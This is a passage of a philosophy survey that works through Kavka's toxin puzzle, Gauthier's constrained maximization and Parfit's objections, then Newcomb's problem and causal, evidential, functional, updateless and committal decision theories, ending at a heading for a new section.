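The ordinary recipient also differs from Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character whom Hieronymi discusses. The professor has strong reasons to write a review but predicts that he will not write it. He could bet on finishing it, which would make him more likely to do what he already has reason to do. The recipient's prediction agrees with her reasons, since she expects not to drink and, on the forward-looking view, should not drink. Her failure to form the intention therefore does not show a weak will.

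### What a decision model can represent

In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) ask to what extent standard decision theory can represent this. They describe a decision problem as a tree that branches wherever the person makes a choice or chance intervenes. Each complete path h through the tree has a payoff, π(h). A plan of action specifies what to do at every choice point the person could still reach while following it.

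If intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, a perfectly rational person's intentions amount to a plan of the kind the standard model already includes. Van Hees and Roy think intentions are still useful to mention, because an intention can settle which of two equally good plans a person follows.

Autonomous effects are harder to represent. Van Hees and Roy begin with Bratman's example of two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber wants to bomb a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. Strategic Bomber wants to destroy a munitions plant and knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door. In a simple tree, each pilot chooses between bombing and not bombing, and bombing leads to the same result for both. But Terror Bomber may be more likely to face prosecution for war crimes, because he intended to kill the children. Since π(h) gives only one payoff for each path,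 it cannot represent this difference.

Van Hees and Roy make two changes. They add an earlier chance event that determines whether the children are at school. Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if they are there, while Strategic Bomber plans to bomb in either case. They also replace π(h) with a payoff ρ(h, p), which depends on both the path h and the plan p that the person is following. An intention has autonomous effects when two plans p and p′ lead along the same path but

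ρ(h, p) ≠ ρ(h, p′).

Suppose that bombing is worth 10 to each pilot's side and that the risk of prosecution lowers Terror Bomber's payoff by 3. When the children are at school, both pilots follow the same path, but Strategic Bomber's plan has a payoff of 10 and Terror Bomber's has a payoff of 7.

This extended model can represent the effects of acting with one intention instead of another, but not the toxin case, because it starts with a person who already has her intentions and the recipient of the offer has yet to form hers. It also gives payoffs only for paths that fit the person's plan, so it cannot represent someone who intends to drink the toxin and then pours it away.

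Van Hees and Roy therefore add forming the intention as a move in the decision tree. The plan with the highest payoff is then to form the intention and not drink the toxin, which brings the money without the illness.

Van Hees and Roy consider two requirements. The first is that a person should not adopt a plan while passing over another with a higher expected payoff. In the toxin puzzle, this favours the plan of forming the intention to drink and then not drinking. The second is that anyone who plans to form an intention to do something must also plan to do it, which rules out that plan. Van Hees and Roy prove that the same conflict can arise whenever forming an intention is a possible move and the person will later have an alternative to the intended act. In any such case, some assignment of payoffs makes it impossible to satisfy both requirements together with their other conditions on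 plans.

The proof does not show which requirement she should give up. Like Wapner's table, the model also assumes that she can form the intention just by deciding to, which Kavka denies.

### Telling the two intentions apart

Suppose she says at eleven o'clock that she has decided to intend to drink the toxin. She may well intend to be in a certain state of mind at midnight, just as a man can intend to become fond of his stepson before he feels any fondness for him. An intention to drink is different, because she would carry it out by emptying the vial tomorrow.

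She can often tell which intention she has from what she is planning. If she intends to drink the toxin, she will plan around drinking it tomorrow afternoon and being ill for a day afterwards. She might cancel a dinner, ask a neighbour to walk the dog, and consider whether a milkshake would hide the taste. If she only intends to have the intention, she will look for ways to change her own mind before midnight, such as repeating a sentence or picturing herself with the empty vial, and she will have no plans for the toxin after the scan.

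These signs can mislead her, since she might cancel the dinner only to convince herself that she is serious. A better test is to imagine that it is 10 a.m. and the money has arrived, and then to ask what she plans to do that afternoon. If she is relying on being free to pour the toxin away, she does not intend to drink it. If she does plan to drink it, she can ask what would make her go through with it. It can't be the million, because in the imagined scene she already has it.

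Her behavior the next day is less reliable evidence of what she intended. She might sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, then lose her nerve at breakfast. Or she might have no such intention at midnight but drink it anyway because she has told all her friends she will and is too embarrassed to back out.

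## Whether to become the kind of agent who would do it

Someone who on the night cannot intend to drink the toxin might have been able, earlier, to become a person who would drink it. Suppose she learns of the billionaire's offer a month before he makes it. She could spend the month making small, unpleasant resolutions, such as taking a cold bath at six every morning, and keeping them until she no longer thought of backing out. When the offer came, she might be able to simply decide to drink, because she would expect to do what she had decided.

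Gauthier and Parfit would both approve of this training if it worked. The forward-looking theory assesses training by its consequences, like any other act. If training costs her k and ensures both that she gets the money and that she drinks, she ends up with M − s − k, and she should train whenever that is more than zero. Darwall notes in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) that having a disposition, acquiring it and acting on it need separate assessments. A disposition can be good to have but not worth acquiring, for instance if the training would take ten years.

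Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether it is rational for the trained woman to drink from the vial that afternoon. Gauthier would say it is, because he accepts the transfer claim that if it is rational to have an intention or disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit thinks she would be acting irrationally, although it was rational to make herself into someone who would act that way. He calls cases like this rational irrationality.

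Their disagreement could also affect the training. Gauthier claimed, in writing about nuclear deterrence, that people who believed retaliation would be irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. If something similar holds for dispositions, a woman who agrees with Parfit will find it harder to train herself, and she may need drugs or hypnosis. Parfit grants that she might then be better off believing Gauthier's theory. But people can seldom acquire a belief directly because it is useful, as Kavka's man looking at the dry street found.

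### Constrained maximization

Gauthier makes his fullest case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to show that people who want only to satisfy their own preferences have reason to act morally. He considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people have agreed to cooperate and each would gain by cheating. A straightforward maximizer cheats, while a constrained maximizer keeps the agreement if she takes the other person to be a constrained maximizer too, and if the arrangement is close to fair and achieves nearly all the available mutual benefit. Otherwise she behaves as a straightforward maximizer does, so someone she knows to be a cheat cannot take advantage of her.

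If people were transparent, constrained maximizers would clearly do better. They would cooperate with each other and protect themselves against cheats, who would never find anyone to exploit. Since people are only translucent, Gauthier needs a calculation. He gives cheating a cooperator a value of 1 and cooperating with a cheat a value of 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual non-cooperation is worth u′, where u″ is larger than u′ and both lie between 0 and 1. He then uses three probabilities:

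- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for one of her own kind, so that he exploits her.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and so the chance of meeting one.

A straightforward maximizer normally gets u′. He does better only when he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, which gains him an extra 1 − u′. So he expects

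u′ + rq(1 − u′).

A constrained maximizer gains an extra u″ − u′ when she and another constrained maximizer recognise each other, and loses u′ when a cheat fools her. So she expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

Her disposition pays when her total is larger than his. Cancelling u′ and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The left side is the ratio of the chance of successful cooperation to the chance of exploitation. The first term on the right compares what a successful cheat gains with what a successful cooperator gains. The second term is the cooperator's risk of becoming a victim. It grows as cheats become more common, because (1 − r)/r is the number of straightforward maximizers for each constrained one.

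If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and r is 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so constrained maximization is the better disposition when p is more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a constrained maximizer expects a utility of about 0.42 and a straightforward maximizer about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.43, so straightforward maximization is better.

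With the same payoffs, the required ratio depends heavily on how common cooperators are:

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

People must read each other well to reach these ratios. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and each person independently has probability a of reading another correctly. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other only if both read correctly, so p is a². A cheat succeeds when his victim misreads him, so q is 1 − a. The ratio p/q then exceeds 3 only if a is above about 0.79. (Gauthier's formula leaves out meetings in which only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other. If the one who trusts gets 0 and the other gets 1, the threshold falls to 0.75.) The traveller in the desert needed a driver only slightly better than chance at reading him, because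 the fee was tiny compared with the value of being rescued. Gauthier's example requires more accuracy because cheating a cooperator adds as much to the payoff as cooperation does.

The formula also treats r as fixed, which is reasonable for one newcomer to a large population but not if everyone is choosing a disposition at once. With a p/q of 3, each person does better as a constrained maximizer than as a cheat only if more than half of the others are constrained maximizers, so universal cheating can sustain itself. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) raises the related objection that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational people face each other, he finds that both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

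### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the ratio is high enough and a woman has become a constrained maximizer. Her partner has recognised this and has already kept his side of the agreement. She will get 2/3 if she keeps hers and 1 if she cheats. The calculation supports having the disposition, but Gauthier needs a further premise to show that she should now keep her word.

His premise is that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, her choices are rational as well. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. It is appealing because it seems odd to praise someone's way of making choices and then condemn the choices she makes that way.

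Parfit's best-known counterexample comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber can see that threats are now useless, and he has less reason to kill anyone because the man is in no state to call the police. But while the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is very hard to believe that beating his children was.

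Gauthier replied that these acts do benefit the man, because they convince the robber that he is insane. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber watches the man swallow the drug and knows what it does. The mad behaviour now convinces nobody and only does harm, yet it still results from a useful disposition.

Before this exchange, Darwall had suggested a better reply. Gauthier's argument concerns dispositions to choose according to a principle, and a man in a drugged frenzy is not following one. Gauthier could therefore agree that the beatings are irrational and still hold that constrained maximizers act rationally. According to Parfit, however, Gauthier instead said that the drug-induced acts are rational, that our ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and that "rationality" was a technical term in the debate. Parfit answered that he had been asking what it is rational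 to do in the ordinary sense of the word. If Gauthier is only stipulating a new meaning for it, his conclusion is trivial.

### The fatal threat

Darwall's suggestion would not help with another of Parfit's examples, in which the person does follow a principle. Parfit and a companion are alone on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. The companion becomes someone who always carries out his threats. He plans to make Parfit his slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and he manages it. The companion sees this and no longer has a reason to threaten him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut.

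If Parfit acts on his disposition, both men die over a coconut. Whether the transfer claim requires this depends on how one states it, and Parfit considers three versions:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that this would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on it if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
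- (C) It is rational to act on it if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better.

Gauthier held (A) at first, and he accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die. Parfit reasonably expected the disposition to help him, which is all (A) requires.

Gauthier later moved to (B), which lets a person abandon a disposition once she learns that acquiring it was a mistake. The fatal threat shows Parfit that he would have been better off without his disposition, so (B) does not tell him to die for it. But Parfit can add that the disposition saved his life last year, because without it he would have obeyed an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it has then made his life go better overall, even if it kills him today, and (B) again implies that he should keep the coconut. Gauthier cannot reply that death is better than slavery, because Parfit adds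 that rescuers have just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

Some people feel that a person who has benefited from being trustworthy should stay trustworthy even when it becomes a burden. Parfit sees the appeal of this for promises, but he finds no similar reason to stay loyal to a disposition to ignore threats. He also argues that Gauthier's own theory counts against (B) here. It would be useful to be disposed to drop one's other dispositions when they become disastrous. On Gauthier's view, it would then be rational to act on that disposition, and so to try to stop ignoring threats. If it is now irrational to keep the disposition to ignore threats, it is hard to see why acting on it should still be rational.

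Version (C) gives the right answer on the island, because the disposition no longer benefits Parfit. But if Gauthier adopts it, he loses his argument about promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating agreements, since others will then deal with them, but it may no longer benefit them when they have to keep their word. If someone is negotiating a new agreement while carrying out an old one, (C) may support keeping her word. But if she could break a promise quickly and in secret, she would do better to become self-interested just long enough to break it, and (C) implies that breaking it would be rational.

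The toxin case works the same way. On (A) and (B), the woman who trained for a month should drink, since the training has made her rich. On (C), she has no such reason to drink by the afternoon, because the money is already in her account and her disposition will now only make her ill. A principle that spares Parfit on the island therefore also lets her refuse to drink.

Gauthier could reply that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her promise, and that it can't be irrational to fail to do the impossible. Parfit answers with the coconut example again, supposing this time that he tries to hand the coconut over and cannot bring himself to. The strength of his habit may protect him from some kinds of blame, but it does not make his death a rational choice. Someone who fails to act only because of her own desires or dispositions could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters for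 assessing her.

Parfit's argument is strong against any version of the transfer claim that relies only on the benefits of having the disposition. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), from 1993 on Gauthier no longer defended the version in his own book and turned to a theory that gives intentions, plans and trust a larger role.

### Compulsion or change of heart

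The examples so far don't show what happens inside a constrained maximizer when she keeps a costly agreement. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) finds two accounts of this in Gauthier's book and argues that each creates a difficulty for Gauthier.

On one view, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. This fits Gauthier's talk of restraining the pursuit of one's own interest. But the mechanism would force her to cooperate, and Gauthier wants people to keep their agreements voluntarily and rationally.

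On the other picture, she has changed what she wants. She now cares more about cooperating with people who share this preference than about what she would gain by cheating. When she keeps her word, she does what she most prefers, so her act is voluntary and rational on the standard theory. But nothing constrains her any longer, because she is now a straightforward maximizer with unusual preferences.

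MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should accept the change of preferences. That would remove the conflict between the disposition and the act, but it would also remove the need for the transfer claim. If a month of cold baths made the woman care more about keeping her resolutions than about avoiding a day's illness, drinking would be her best option in the afternoon. She would then be like Mele's person with a heroic commitment to her intentions.

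Darwall raises the same possibility but qualifies it. It works if acting rationally means satisfying one's present preferences, as Gauthier assumes. On the Self-interest Theory, which Parfit discusses, the rational act is the one that makes a person's life go best, and that may not be the act she wants to do. A woman may now want very much to repay the driver, but her life as a whole may go better if she keeps the money. If the driver knew that she always acted in her own long-term interest, her present wish to pay, however strong, would not reassure him.

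A defender of the mechanism could say that it has to be permanent, because other people will trust a constrained maximizer only if they believe she cannot switch off her disposition once they have done their part. MacIntosh agrees that this gives her an excellent reason, at the start, to want a disposition she cannot drop, but it does not show that her later acts are rational. In his view, she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally later, and when the time comes she may well wish she could drop the disposition.

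### Whether a useful theory is a true one

Gauthier originally argued from the standard Self-interest Theory. He observed that people who accept it do worse than people who accept his own theory, on which acts are rational if they come from advantageous dispositions. The standard theory therefore implies that people should adopt his theory instead, and from this he concluded that his theory is correct.

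The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that this argument does not support Gauthier's conclusion, whether the standard theory is true or false. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its recommendation to believe Gauthier's theory is no evidence for that theory.

Gauthier then argued for his view directly, without starting from the standard theory. Parfit doubts that this helps if Gauthier's main claim is still that people would be better off believing the view. Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and he agrees that these beliefs could be both beneficial and false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Even without a demon, one belief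 about rationality might be good for some people and the opposite belief good for others, though both can't be true.

Darwall offers Gauthier a more careful argument that avoids Kagan's objection. The first premise describes an ideal rational person as someone whose dispositions to choose serve her preferences at least as well as any others would. The second is that an act is rational only if it follows a principle by which such a person would govern her choices. The argument does not start from a theory of rational acts, so Gauthier does not have to rely on one he later rejects. On this reading, Gauthier asks which disposition a person would choose only to illustrate what makes a disposition rational.

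This makes the dispute much deeper than a disagreement about promises. Parfit starts from the aim that one's life go well and asks separately whether each disposition or act serves it. A disposition may serve that aim while an act that flows from the disposition does not, and he sees no reason to expect the two to match. Gauthier, as Darwall reads him, thinks that which acts are rational depends entirely on how a rational person would choose.

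But Darwall also finds a serious tension in Gauthier's position. For Gauthier, a person is rational because her dispositions satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. If satisfying preferences makes a disposition rational, why doesn't it also make an act rational? Moral philosophers who say that people should follow whichever rules have the best results face a similar problem. They have to explain why someone should follow such a rule when breaking it would have better results.

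Darwall himself proposes that we stop defining the rational person by her success. Following Kant, he suggests that she governs herself by principles she could choose for everyone from a standpoint impartial between rational people. This removes the tension, but Gauthier would not want to accept it, because he hoped to persuade people who care only about their own preferences, and nothing in Darwall's ideal guarantees that those who live up to it will be better off. Someone could accept the ideal and still have no argument that the million dollars makes it rational to drink the toxin.

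### Whether the reward depends on the act

David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but not to retaliate. Gauthier replied with another argument, that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that a useful disposition does not require the costly acts in the relevant sense, because its success does not depend on them. If it did, the acts would not be bad for the agent. The benefit comes from being disposed to act, and the acts themselves are unwelcome side effects.

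A patient can have good reason to take a drug that will make her sick. In one sense she should be sick this evening, because she should have taken the drug, but the sickness does not cure her and she would avoid it if she could. Similarly, Parfit can agree that it should be true that a trustworthy person will keep a costly promise, and still consider keeping it irrational.

Gauthier also complained that on the standard theory it can be a curse to be rational. But he admits that this can also happen on his own theory, since someone might reward people for reasoning badly about what is true. Parfit observes that Gauthier could remove this curse too, by counting any reasoning as good if it benefits the reasoner, but nobody would think that an improvement. Any theory of rationality has to allow that people sometimes gain from being irrational.

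In the blog post *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell separated dispositions that are valuable all things considered from those that are valuable because of the acts they lead to. The habit of ignoring threats is valuable mainly because other people notice it, whereas a rule against killing is valuable because people who follow it act better than people who try to work out when a murder would do some good. Chappell at first thought that if a disposition of the second kind is rational, the acts it leads to are always rational too. A month later, in *Callous vs Caring Consequentialists* (2009), he called this a mistake and limited the claim to dispositions that serve as reliable rules of thumb, since in imperfect people a disposition can lead to good acts for quite different reasons.

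In 2010 Chappell brought the argument to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and decision-making, where many people sided with something like Gauthier's view. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (Chappell 2010) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choices. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Irene takes only the closed box and finds a million dollars in it, while Rachel takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. Chappell denies that Rachel envies Irene's choice. In his view, she wishes she had had Irene's disposition when the predictor was deciding what to put in the box, and that she could then have surprised everyone by taking both.

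Several readers objected that Chappell relied on the wrong examples. He had imagined a demon who tortures anyone whose reasoning is good enough, whatever that person does. One reader answered that the decision theories popular on the forum are meant for situations where outcomes depend on what a person would do, not on why she would do it. This is a fair restriction. The driver in the desert does not care whether the traveller pays out of honour, habit or a theory of rationality. The restriction also separates Schelling's case from the promise cases, because the robber leaves when he sees that threats will not open the safe, and beating the children does nothing to make him leave.

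However, the restriction does not exclude the case of the fatal threat. In Chappell's version, Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe complies, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch leads him to threaten Joe again, and Joe ignores the threat and is killed. Tom had stayed away because of what Joe would do if threatened, regardless of Joe's reasons for doing it, so Joe's disposition was rewarded in just the way the readers had in mind.

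Another reader objected that Chappell was wrong to treat disposition and act as separable, since actions only ever come from dispositions. A perfect predictor will already know if someone is disposed to take both boxes, which is a good reason to care about one's dispositions before the prediction. But Joe faces a threat that his disposition was supposed to prevent, and he still has to decide whether to shine Tom's shoes. Chappell replied to his critics that he was making the purely theoretical claim that a desirable disposition and a rational action are different things, even if they usually go together.

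A reader who favoured standard game theory argued that Joe wants Tom to believe he will ignore threats, but does not really want to be irrational, since ignoring threats is Joe's best strategy once Tom believes this. This is right as long as Tom never threatens Joe, because Joe then loses nothing by the strategy. The argument fails for the traveller in the desert, because once the driver has believed him and taken him home, the traveller's best response is to keep his money.

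The most practical suggestion was that Joe should have chosen a better disposition. He could have become someone who ignores threats unless they obviously come from a glitch, which would have discouraged deliberate threats just as well. Parfit had considered a similar exception, for threats that would be disastrous to ignore, and gave two reasons not to rely on it. Any exception might make the disposition less effective, since threateners could try to exploit it. And anyone who allows exceptions for threats must allow them for promises too. A constrained maximizer could then keep all her agreements except those she could safely break, and people who could recognize her disposition would stop making agreements with her.

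## Judging the policy instead of the act

Gauthier argued that a costly act is rational when it comes from a disposition worth having, but Parfit's coconut case is a strong objection to that step. Some decision theorists defend many of the same acts in a different way. They think the traveller who has arrived in the city should choose between policies rather than between paying the driver and walking away. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation of a given kind. On their view, he should follow the policy that does best for people in his position, counting everything that happens to them because others foresee what they will do. On a closely related proposal, he should ask which output of his own way of deciding would do best.

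On either proposal, paying is rational because it is the best answer to the question he should be asking, not because it comes from a useful disposition. Counterexamples to the transfer claim therefore do not directly refute either proposal.

### Newcomb's problem

The proposal to judge the policy instead of the act grew out of a dispute over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman is offered an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

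According to evidential decision theory, the woman should choose the act that would be the best news, which here means taking only the closed box and leaving the $1,000. If she does, the closed box is 99% likely to be full, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the closed one is only 1% likely to be full, so she can expect $11,000.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. Whatever the chance that the box is full, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, so she should take both. This is the forward-looking theory applied to a predictor. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so people who reason this way usually leave with $1,000.

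*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) works out how closely the forecast must track the choice for the two theories to disagree. Let x be the sure sum and z the large one. Taking one box is better news whenever

P(forecast "both" | she takes both) − P(forecast "both" | she takes one) > x/z.

With Nozick's amounts, a difference of more than 0.001 is enough. The earlier condition for being a drinker in the toxin case has the same form.

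The analysis extends to rules that leave the choice partly to chance. Suppose an agent following a rule takes both boxes with probability t, and the predictor expects "both" with probability q(t). The rule is worth xt + z(1 − q(t)). If q always rises with t at a rate below x/z, the best rule is always to take both boxes. If the rate is always above x/z, the best rule is never to take both. In other cases, a mixed rule can be best. For example, if the predictor fills the box for anyone at least as likely to leave the $1,000 as to take it, the best rule is to toss a fair coin, which is worth $1,000,500 on average.

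Evidential decision theory does badly when an act is only a symptom of a harmful condition. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A woman who enjoys smoking would quit if she followed this theory, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Quitting cannot remove the lesion, so she would lose a pleasure for nothing.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

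In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares look for a theory on which the woman would leave the $1,000 and also smoke. They start by distinguishing a good predictor, which has a model of how she decides and has worked out what she will do, from a lesion, which has no such model.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the displays subjunctive dependence. In their view, an accurate forecast depends in this way on the woman's decision procedure, the mathematical function that maps her beliefs, aims and observations to a choice.

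An agent who follows functional decision theory reasons in four steps:

1. She considers her decision procedure as it applies to what she now observes.
2. For each choice it could yield, she supposes that it yields that choice, and changes everything that depends on it, including her own act and any accurate forecast of it.
3. She holds everything else fixed, such as lesions and the fall of a coin.
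4. She works out the expected value of each scenario and makes the choice that goes with the best one.

Let V be the value of the outcome, a a possible choice and x what she observes. Write do(…) for setting something to a value and updating only what depends on it. The causal theory then maximizes

E(V | do(act = a), x),

while the functional theory maximizes

E(V | do(output of her procedure on x = a)).

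The formulas differ in what the agent supposes to be different and in how they use her observation, x. A causal decision theorist updates her beliefs on x, while the functional formula uses x only to identify which output the agent is choosing.

Suppose the traveller at the cash machine owes a $1,000 fee, the driver is 99% accurate at predicting whether he will pay, and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. If his decision procedure yields "pay" in this situation, his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If it yields "refuse", the driver very probably left him behind, and his expected loss is $990,000. So he pays, although he is already safe. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, he should keep the money, because he knows he has arrived.

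Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing both boxes full. On the functional theory, the agent should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million, because that output has an expected value of about $990,000 and the alternative about $11,000. This has the same structure as paying the driver, yet many people who would pay would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how the stories are told, and take the comparison to favour leaving the $1,000. One could equally conclude that paying the driver looks rational because of gratitude, and that this appearance mostly disappears when boxes replace him.

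### Why no separate act of binding is needed

A causal decision theorist would sign a contract that forced her to leave the $1,000, as long as she could sign before the predictor made the forecast. She would turn down a contract that forced her to give up smoking. So by her own theory, it is rational to bind herself in advance in the first case but not in the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that a theory of rational choice would advise people to stop following it. Binding oneself also takes foresight and may cost money, and a man dying in a desert rarely has a way to do it. An agent who follows functional decision theory acts as she would have bound herself to act, so anyone who can predict her can treat her as already bound. Yudkowsky and Soares had artificial agents partly in mind, since programs are easier to copy and often easier to predict than people.

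The toxin case fits the theory less neatly, because the scanner detects the intention to drink and does not predict the drinking itself. Suppose a woman will have the intention at midnight only if her decision procedure would yield "drink" in the afternoon, because she would foresee a refusal if it didn't. Drinking then goes with M − s and refusing with nothing, so the theory recommends drinking. This gives her the reason to drink that Kavka thought was missing, and she can form the intention. But suppose instead she makes sincere resolutions at night and drops them the next morning, without noticing the pattern. Her intention then does not depend on what she would do in the afternoon, so the theory recommends refusing.

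### A coin that has already landed

Travellers who pay the driver are at least alive, but in a case that decision theorists call counterfactual mugging, the person who pays gets nothing. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks a woman for $100. On heads, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, she knows this, and they will never play again.

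Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

if we ignore the predictor's rare mistakes, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Once the coin has landed, paying only costs her $100. The $10,000 belongs to a course of events that she knows did not happen.

Under updateless decision theory, she should pay. The theory ranks policies by the probabilities she had before she observed anything, and she uses her observation only to determine which part of the best policy to carry out. This is distinct from subjunctive dependence. Someone could accept that accurate forecasts depend on her decision procedure, yet update on the coin landing tails and keep her $100, because her decision procedure doesn't affect how the coin lands.

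The traveller's position is less clear-cut. If the driver is very reliable, being in the city is strong evidence that the traveller will pay, so he may doubt that he could be there and refuse. The coin landing tails is no evidence about whether the woman will pay, so her case tests the updateless idea by itself. The functional formula above still uses her earlier probabilities, so it also favours paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies.

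| Theory | Newcomb's closed box | Harmless smoking, with a lesion | Traveller in the city | Coin on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Leaves the $1,000 | Abstains | Keeps his money | Keeps her money |
| Causal | Takes both | Smokes | Keeps his money | Keeps her money |
| Functional | Leaves the $1,000 | Smokes | Pays | Pays |

The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that relying on earlier probabilities would have absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By my earlier beliefs, the avocado sandwich is better. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless choice, replied that the theory compares policies, and that by my earlier beliefs the best policy was to eat whichever I turned out to prefer. His reply works, because updateless choice uses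 information in the ordinary way when nothing else depends on what I would do. It departs from ordinary choice when my response to one observation affects what happens in cases where I observe something else, as the woman's response to tails affects what she gets on heads.

### Eve's apple

Academic philosophers approached similar questions by asking what people lose when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a case from a 2004 article by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth an amount proportional to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

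Taking any one piece doesn't change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, so whatever she does about the others, she does slightly better by taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, though she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself at the start, she could accept the first hundred pieces, stop, and stay in Eden with nearly the whole apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her reasoning is sound, and that rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

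This relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which holds that counterintuitive results do not count against a theory of choice if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects it because an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and a theory's success in that problem does not excuse bad results for an Eve who cannot. Omniscience would help her too, and nobody thinks that a theory may therefore give bad advice to people who are not omniscient. The excuse would be reasonable if no rule could save an agent who cannot bind herself, but Meacham describes a rule that does.

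He calls it committal decision theory. A comprehensive strategy S specifies what to do in every decision problem a person might face, given what she then believes and wants. Its value is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over the possible ways w that things could go, iu(w) is the value she initially placed on w, and ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that she follows S. (One can read the supposition causally or evidentially.) She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. For Eve, this means stopping after some finite number of pieces. She needs no willpower and need not have committed herself to anything beforehand. What she has learned still counts, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs.

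The rule has problems, some of which Meacham points out himself. It is unclear which initial probabilities it should use, and he suggests the first ones the person ever had, those she should have had with no evidence at all, or those of an ideal person in her situation. Under the evidential version, a woman should also leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. And following the rule is dangerous for people who cannot rely on themselves. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar. Her best strategy is to go there and not drink, so the rule requires her to go, although she expects to drink there.

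Being able to bind oneself would not solve the causal theory's problems in every case either. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her forecast before the woman was born, no contract the woman signs can affect it. Neal shows that even choosing a whole strategy at the start can leave a causal reasoner without a stable decision. He adds a second stage, involving insurance, to Newcomb's problem. If the woman tries to settle both choices at once, each tentative decision changes her beliefs about the forecast in a way that favours a different decision. If she takes the stages in order and predicts her own later choice, she seems able to reach a stable decision.

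### The bomb

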